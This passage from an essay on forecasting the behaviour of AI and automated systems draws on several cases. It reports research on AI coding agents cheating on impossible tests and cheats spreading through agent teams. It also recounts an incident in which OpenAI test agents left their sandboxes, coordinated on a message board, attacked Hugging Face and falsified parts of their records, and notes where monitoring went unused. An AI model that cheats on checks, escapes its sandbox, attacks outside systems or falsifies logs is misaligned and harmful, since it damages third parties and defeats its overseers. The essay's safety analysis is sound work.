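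Recognising everything in an AI system's output can take longer. The news report *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) describes a second new result in the November paper. While proving its main theorem, the AI also proved that checking a list for duplicates with a circuit of simple logical operations takes more than a fixed number of operations per item. This was the first result of its kind, and OpenAI missed it until two outside mathematicians pointed it out. A guardrail with access to every entry in the chart can similarly miss a split dose.

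### Old ideas and faster search

AI systems can also use existing techniques to produce results that are new to everyone. An elliptic curve has an equation of the form *y*² = *x*³ + *ax* + *b*. Its rank is the largest number of independent solutions in fractions that each generate infinitely many others. Curves of high rank are very hard to find, and the record rose only from 28 in 2006 to 29 in 2024.

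In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, found an elliptic curve of rank at least 30 and then one of rank at least 31. Bischoff reports in *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* that Claude beat the record in days, whereas human searches had taken years. Epoch AI had posed finding a rank-30 curve as a challenge in *Elliptic Curves over ℚ of Large Rank*, hoping that an AI would solve it through "a useful new idea".

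Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November that all the new record curves came from an existing technique, which Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. It finds promising curves by slicing a particular surface. The record rank is now at least 32. Samuel Li, who took part in the search, estimates that the searchers have examined about 10^19 curves and found three of that rank. Li has also found several other surfaces that work well, but nobody seems to have a method for reaching ever higher ranks.

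The hospital's ten-step plans raised the same difficulty. Mathematicians could describe a rank-30 curve long before anyone found one, and thirty independent starting points are enough to show that a curve has that rank. A predictor might lack the computing time to find such a curve in advance, but a guardrail shown the curve and its points could recognise it without a new concept.

AI systems rely on existing ideas in more ordinary work too. The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to meet the same standards as people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November 2026, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met them. In research tasks, the models mostly reused existing ideas.

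This is good evidence of what these models usually do, but weaker evidence of what AI systems can do at their best. Most office tasks don't need a new concept, and the model behind the matrix result was unreleased. Most actions on the ward would probably be routine too. That would help A forecast a rate, but to foresee every safety-relevant action, A would still have to predict the exceptions.

The difference may arise partly because success is easier to check in some tasks than in others. A game has a score, and a computer can check a proof or a curve, so an AI system can try many ideas and keep the ones that work. It is harder to tell whether a research plan is good. If this explanation is right, new shortcuts on the ward are most likely in tasks where success is easy to measure, such as finishing the medication round early.

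### Cheating that spreads through a group

A group can start behaving differently even if none of its members has a new idea. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on this with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent got a programming problem with a test that no correct program could pass. The instructions told agents to report a task they couldn't complete and forbade them to write code just to satisfy a test, so an agent that wrote such code was cheating.

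Most of the experiments used the model gpt-5.6-luna. In some experiments, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' programs. The record usually showed whether an automatic check had accepted each program.

| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted a program | 33% |
| In a team, with only honest work in the record | 4% |
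| In a team, with an accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat | 34% |

Vaid traced the high rate in the second row to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that programs passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. The reviewer in the last row rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the agents could still see the cheats.

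If a company tests agents one at a time, finds that 7 percent cheat, and then puts 16 of them in a team, it would expect about one to cheat. If the agents act independently at first, the chance that at least one cheats is 1 − 0.93^16, or 69 percent. But if an automatic check accepts that cheat and all 16 agents see it, the company should expect about 15 to cheat in the next round. The single-agent rate can also overestimate cheating in teams. When Vaid put agents in teams of 7 or 256 with an empty record, only 2 of 314 cheated.

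The instructions already described the cheat, so a predictor wouldn't need a new concept to avoid these errors. It would need a record of what each agent had seen, and its makers would need to have tested agents in groups. A forecast based on that record would separate the agents with a 4 percent chance of cheating from those with a 94 percent chance.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Agents saw the programs of six neighbours, with no label showing whether a check had accepted them. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 percent over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents posted warnings, 12 percent were cheating after three rounds.

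Cheating didn't always carry over to a new problem. None of the 3,055 agents cheated on the networks' second problem. But in a separate experiment, agents moved on to a new problem within the same conversation. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had started with an empty record.

Results also depend on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In an informal test described in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, Mawer (2026) planted an approved cheat in a software project and ran Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, on it 200 times. Claude Code neither copied nor removed the cheat in any run. These results may not carry over to other settings, since Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one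 of OpenAI's models.

All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The technology site tbreak describes a Google DeepMind case study in which one agent's trick for fooling an automatic grader spread through a shared library. After solving 37 problems honestly, the group cleared the remaining 34 in 27 minutes. About 24 percent of the agents objected by checking the false proofs, warning others or filing complaints, but they had no way to stop the cheating. Testing one agent alone could not have shown how the group would divide.

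It can be hard to tell whether agents in real use have influenced each other. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI agents that shared a message board broke into another company's systems. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that they may have found the board only because they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's main comparisons avoid this problem because the agents were copies of the same model and Vaid controlled what each group saw.

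## Unforeseen behaviour in real use and in large tests

In experiments like Vaid's, researchers decide what each agent sees and can repeat the test. When something unexpected happens in real use, investigators have to reconstruct it from records and may never agree on the cause. But people and AI systems in real use can do things that no experimenter listed, and the records often show what those in charge had expected.

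### The flash crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered in a little over half an hour. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent.

Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published the official account, *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, in September 2010. *The Flash Crash*, a study of the trading records by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes its main findings. The trouble began with the E-mini, an electronically traded contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. It used a program set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price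 or speed.

| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The program starts selling |
| 2:32 to 2:45 | It sells about 35,000 contracts. Fast trading programs and other traders buy them at first, and some of these buyers sell shares at the same time, which spreads the fall to the stock market |
| 2:45:28 | Buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1 percent of the number that morning. The exchange's computer pauses trading in the E-mini |
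| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises, then starts to recover |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 percent away from those at 2:40 |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price |

The 9 percent rule made the program sell more whenever others traded more. If 30,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 2,700 in the next. If nervous traders then doubled the volume by passing contracts back and forth, it would try to sell 5,400, even though nobody new wanted to keep them. Kirilenko and colleagues found that the traders who buy and sell all day without building up large holdings never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the fund wanted to sell.

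They also ran something close to a test of prediction. They sorted trading accounts into types using data from 3 to 5 May, then compared each type's behaviour on those days with its behaviour in the crash. The fastest traders' buying and selling kept the same statistical relationship to price changes, but the slower market makers' did not. A predictor trained on the earlier days could therefore have described the fastest traders about as well during the crash as before it, without indicating what would happen to prices. These traders were behaving as before in a new setting, since the fund's sale changed its position by more in one day than any other trader had changed theirs that year.

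This result describes the average behaviour of a whole group, so it doesn't show that anyone could have predicted a particular program's next order. The official account also relied partly on an early version of the same study, so the two sources are not independent.

Some people had foreseen a crash of this general kind. Kirilenko and colleagues cite a 2008 model by Huang and Wang in which a sudden excess of sell orders overwhelms the market makers and causes a crash without any bad news. The exchange had also prepared for one by programming its computer to pause trading if a chain of automatic orders was about to move the E-mini's price by more than 6 index points, roughly half a percent. This safeguard didn't depend on predicting who would sell or why, and the E-mini stopped falling after a five-second pause.

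However, the pause covered only one market. According to CME Group, which runs the exchange, some shares kept falling while the E-mini was already rising. The New York Stock Exchange had slowed trading in three of them, but orders moved to other trading venues that may have had fewer buyers, and one share in the consulting company Accenture sold for a cent. Nasdaq then announced that it would cancel trades more than 60 percent away from the market price. This limited the damage, but a dose of blood thinner cannot be cancelled once a patient has taken it.

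#### Could anyone have seen it coming?

The causes are still disputed. Nanex, a company that sells market data, argues that the fund's program never placed orders that trade immediately with a waiting buyer. Menkveld and Yueshen found that half its orders were of this kind, and suggest that the usual link between the prices of the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. Others blame faulty trading systems or deliberate manipulation. The timing CME Group observed suggests that the E-mini alone doesn't explain the lowest share prices, though the company had an interest in showing this.

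Researchers also dispute whether the crash was predictable. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara had developed a measure called VPIN, which uses imbalances between buying and selling to estimate how dangerous the market has become for market makers. López de Prado told Bloomberg in October 2010 that it could have given two hours' warning of a high risk (quoted in Andersen and Bondarenko, *VPIN under Ideal Trade Classification*). In *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Andersen and Bondarenko found that the measure reached its record high after the crash and predicted short-term price swings poorly. Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara (2014) replied, in a rejoinder with the same title, that their critics had tested a method they didn't advocate.

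Even if VPIN was high two hours before the crash, this would be weak evidence that it works as an alarm, because one crash can't show how often VPIN is high on ordinary days. An alarm that went off on 5 percent of trading days would give about a dozen false warnings a year, and regulators who closed the market each time would soon ignore it.

### Waymo's cars on the freeway

Flash crashes are too rare for anyone to know their rate with much confidence. Driverless taxis make so many trips that their crash rate is much easier to measure. Waymo reports that its cars have far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

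Waymo did this analysis itself, and the result depends on which human drivers count as comparable. But a large difference would probably remain even with a fair amount of error in the comparison. Waymo can also use its crash rate to forecast how many injury crashes its fleet will have over a given distance, as long as conditions stay the same.

The record is less informative about rarer harms. Human drivers in the US have a little over one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so even they would have only about three over 250 million miles, which is too few for a precise comparison.

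On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101, according to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from freeways. The order changed the company's permits for carrying passengers and for driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). The department called the freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety".

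Waymo was banned from California freeways after repeated mistakes. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* describes repeated drives into work zones and a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past a police traffic break, in which patrol cars hold back the traffic behind them. Waymo had already halted freeway rides once that year because of safety problems.

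Waymo says that no collisions or injuries resulted. If so, these incidents added nothing to its count of injury crashes, and a forecast of that count could have been exactly right without predicting any of them. Even if such mistakes sometimes hurt people, the average injury rate might hardly change. Suppose a car meets a closure once in 100,000 miles, always drives into it, and injures someone one time in a thousand. Over 100 million miles, the fleet would meet 1,000 closures and have about one injury crash as a result. Its overall injury rate would still look excellent, even though the cars failed at every closure.

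This is the difference between the first two forecasting tasks on the ward. The fleet's record estimates P(harm), the probability of harm over its usual mix of roads. A road worker behind the cones needs to know P(harm | *a*, *s*), the probability of harm if a car drives on (*a*) when the lane ahead is closed (*s*).

Three cars went into the same closure. If three drivers each had an independent 1 percent chance of missing the signs, the chance that all three would miss them would be one in a million. But cars that run the same software can all misread the same cones for the same reason, so an error rate measured one car at a time is a poor guide to how many will fail together.

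The cars were driving along a lane, which they do routinely, and every road engineer knows that lanes close. The police traffic break is a little more like the green sticker on the ward, because its meaning depends on a convention between people. But the convention is old, and developers could have included it in their tests. After the first freeway pause, the type of incident that followed was even less surprising, though nobody could have predicted where and when each one would happen.

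The regulator limited the danger without improving anyone's forecasts. It removed freeways from the conditions in which Waymo's driverless cars could operate in California, much as the hospital might let its AI system reorder rounds only on fully staffed nights. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). The taxis continued to run on city streets, where most of the evidence about freeway construction doesn't apply. But passengers also lose all the freeway trips that would have gone well.

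### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI had a more serious problem in July 2026 than Waymo had on public roads. It arose during a test that was supposed to have no contact with the outside world. The test measured how well OpenAI's models could exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent had to attack a practice target in a specified way and bring back a hidden code as proof. To find out the most that the models could do, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers.

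The test relied on an implicit forecast that the agents would stay inside their sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) and work separately. In its first statement about the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the setting "a highly isolated environment". In its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company said it had tested and validated the sandbox. OpenAI had monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it didn't run them on these tests.

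METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what the agents did instead. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. On 8 July, an agent stuck on its task set up a message board on a service the sandboxes shared, and more than 50 others found it within a few hours. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others.

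The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the agents OpenAI launched. But of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent took part, some perhaps only briefly. As in Vaid's teams, a forecast for the average agent would have been badly wrong for agents that could see what the others were doing. Some agents refused, and a few tried to stop the others.

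#### Why the agents did it

OpenAI at first said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to get the solutions to the test. A month later, METR's investigators concluded that this was probably not the main reason. Most of the activity came from agents whose tasks seemed impossible. These agents had already worked out the hidden codes by cheating, but they expected the automatic scorer to check the record of their work too and reject any code obtained improperly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

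The agents were mistaken about the scorer. OpenAI's version checked only the code, so they could have submitted what they had and passed. Their mistake makes their behaviour hard to predict from their incentives. A predictor given the real scoring rule, and assuming the agents wanted a high score, would have expected them to submit the code and stop. To do better, it would have needed information about the agents' false belief. The agents were not grounded in the sense used by Bellot and colleagues, whose theorem shows how much less an observer can rule out in that case.

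Some agents also ran experiments that would probably ruin their chances on their own tasks, because the results might help the rest of the group. A predictor that treated each agent as working for itself would have missed this too.

METR's account of the motive is uncertain. Its investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, so they had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had falsified small parts of the record, apparently as trials. For a predictor that learns from such records, a false entry is worse than a missing one because it may look normal.

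#### Was it a surprise?

According to The Decoder, Anthropic had already reported similar incidents in which agents left their sandboxes to cheat on tests, and METR had documented dozens more at the major AI companies. The scale of the cooperation and what it achieved seem to be new. OpenAI knows of no earlier case of a group of AI agents carrying out an unauthorised attack.

OpenAI also had its own warnings. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to one of the ExploitGym runs. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity caused the shared service to fail. OpenAI rebuilt the service, incidentally erasing the message board. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board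 the next day.

So the message board was new to the managers who handled the failure in July, but not to the team that had seen one in May. A predictor with the team's observations could have forecast another board without forming any new concept. Foreseeing that the board would lead to the Hugging Face breach would have been much harder, although Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

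After the incident, OpenAI estimated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is encouraging because a monitor only has to detect the first steps, not predict the rest. But OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, so the same monitors may do worse on the next surprise. OpenAI also found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100 with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. Like other forecasts from tests, an estimate of this tendency based on this test could therefore be far too high for ordinary use.

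Hugging Face did much to limit the damage. Its staff detected the intrusion and cut off the agents by 13 July, before they knew whose agents they were. Luck may also have helped, because many of the agents' runs ended at once early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators that METR identified. METR doesn't know why they ended. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, after agents had also gained control of part of its research infrastructure. The company then stopped the tests and restricted access to the main model. It reports no effect on customer data, but the agents did obtain some of Hugging Face's internal data.

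### Counting the forecasts that came true

One counterexample refutes the claim that a system foresees every safety-relevant action, and in each of these cases someone relied on an expectation that turned out to be false. But these cases don't show how often forecasts fail, because newspapers and regulators investigate failures and rarely report on a sandbox that worked or a car that drove around a closure. To estimate the failure rate, we would need to know how many forecasts succeeded under similar conditions and how many failures went unnoticed.

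One event is too few to estimate a rate precisely, even when the count is complete. Suppose a market has one flash crash in 1,000 trading days. If crashes are independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about one in 40,000 days to one in 180. The estimate is even worse if someone chose those 1,000 days because they included a crash.

The cases also do not rule out that a predictor could have succeeded. The closest thing to a guardrail in any of them was the exchange's automatic pause, which seems to have worked in the one market it covered. OpenAI's failures were as much in using information as in predicting, since it did not run its monitors on these tests and its staff did not act on much of what they had seen.

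It is equally easy to exaggerate how foreseeable the events were, because anyone who knows the outcome can pick out the warnings. In a fair test, a predictor would get only the records up to 7 July, mixed with records from many test runs that ended harmlessly. It would have to identify which run would lead to a break-in, and each harmless run it flagged to be stopped would count as an error.
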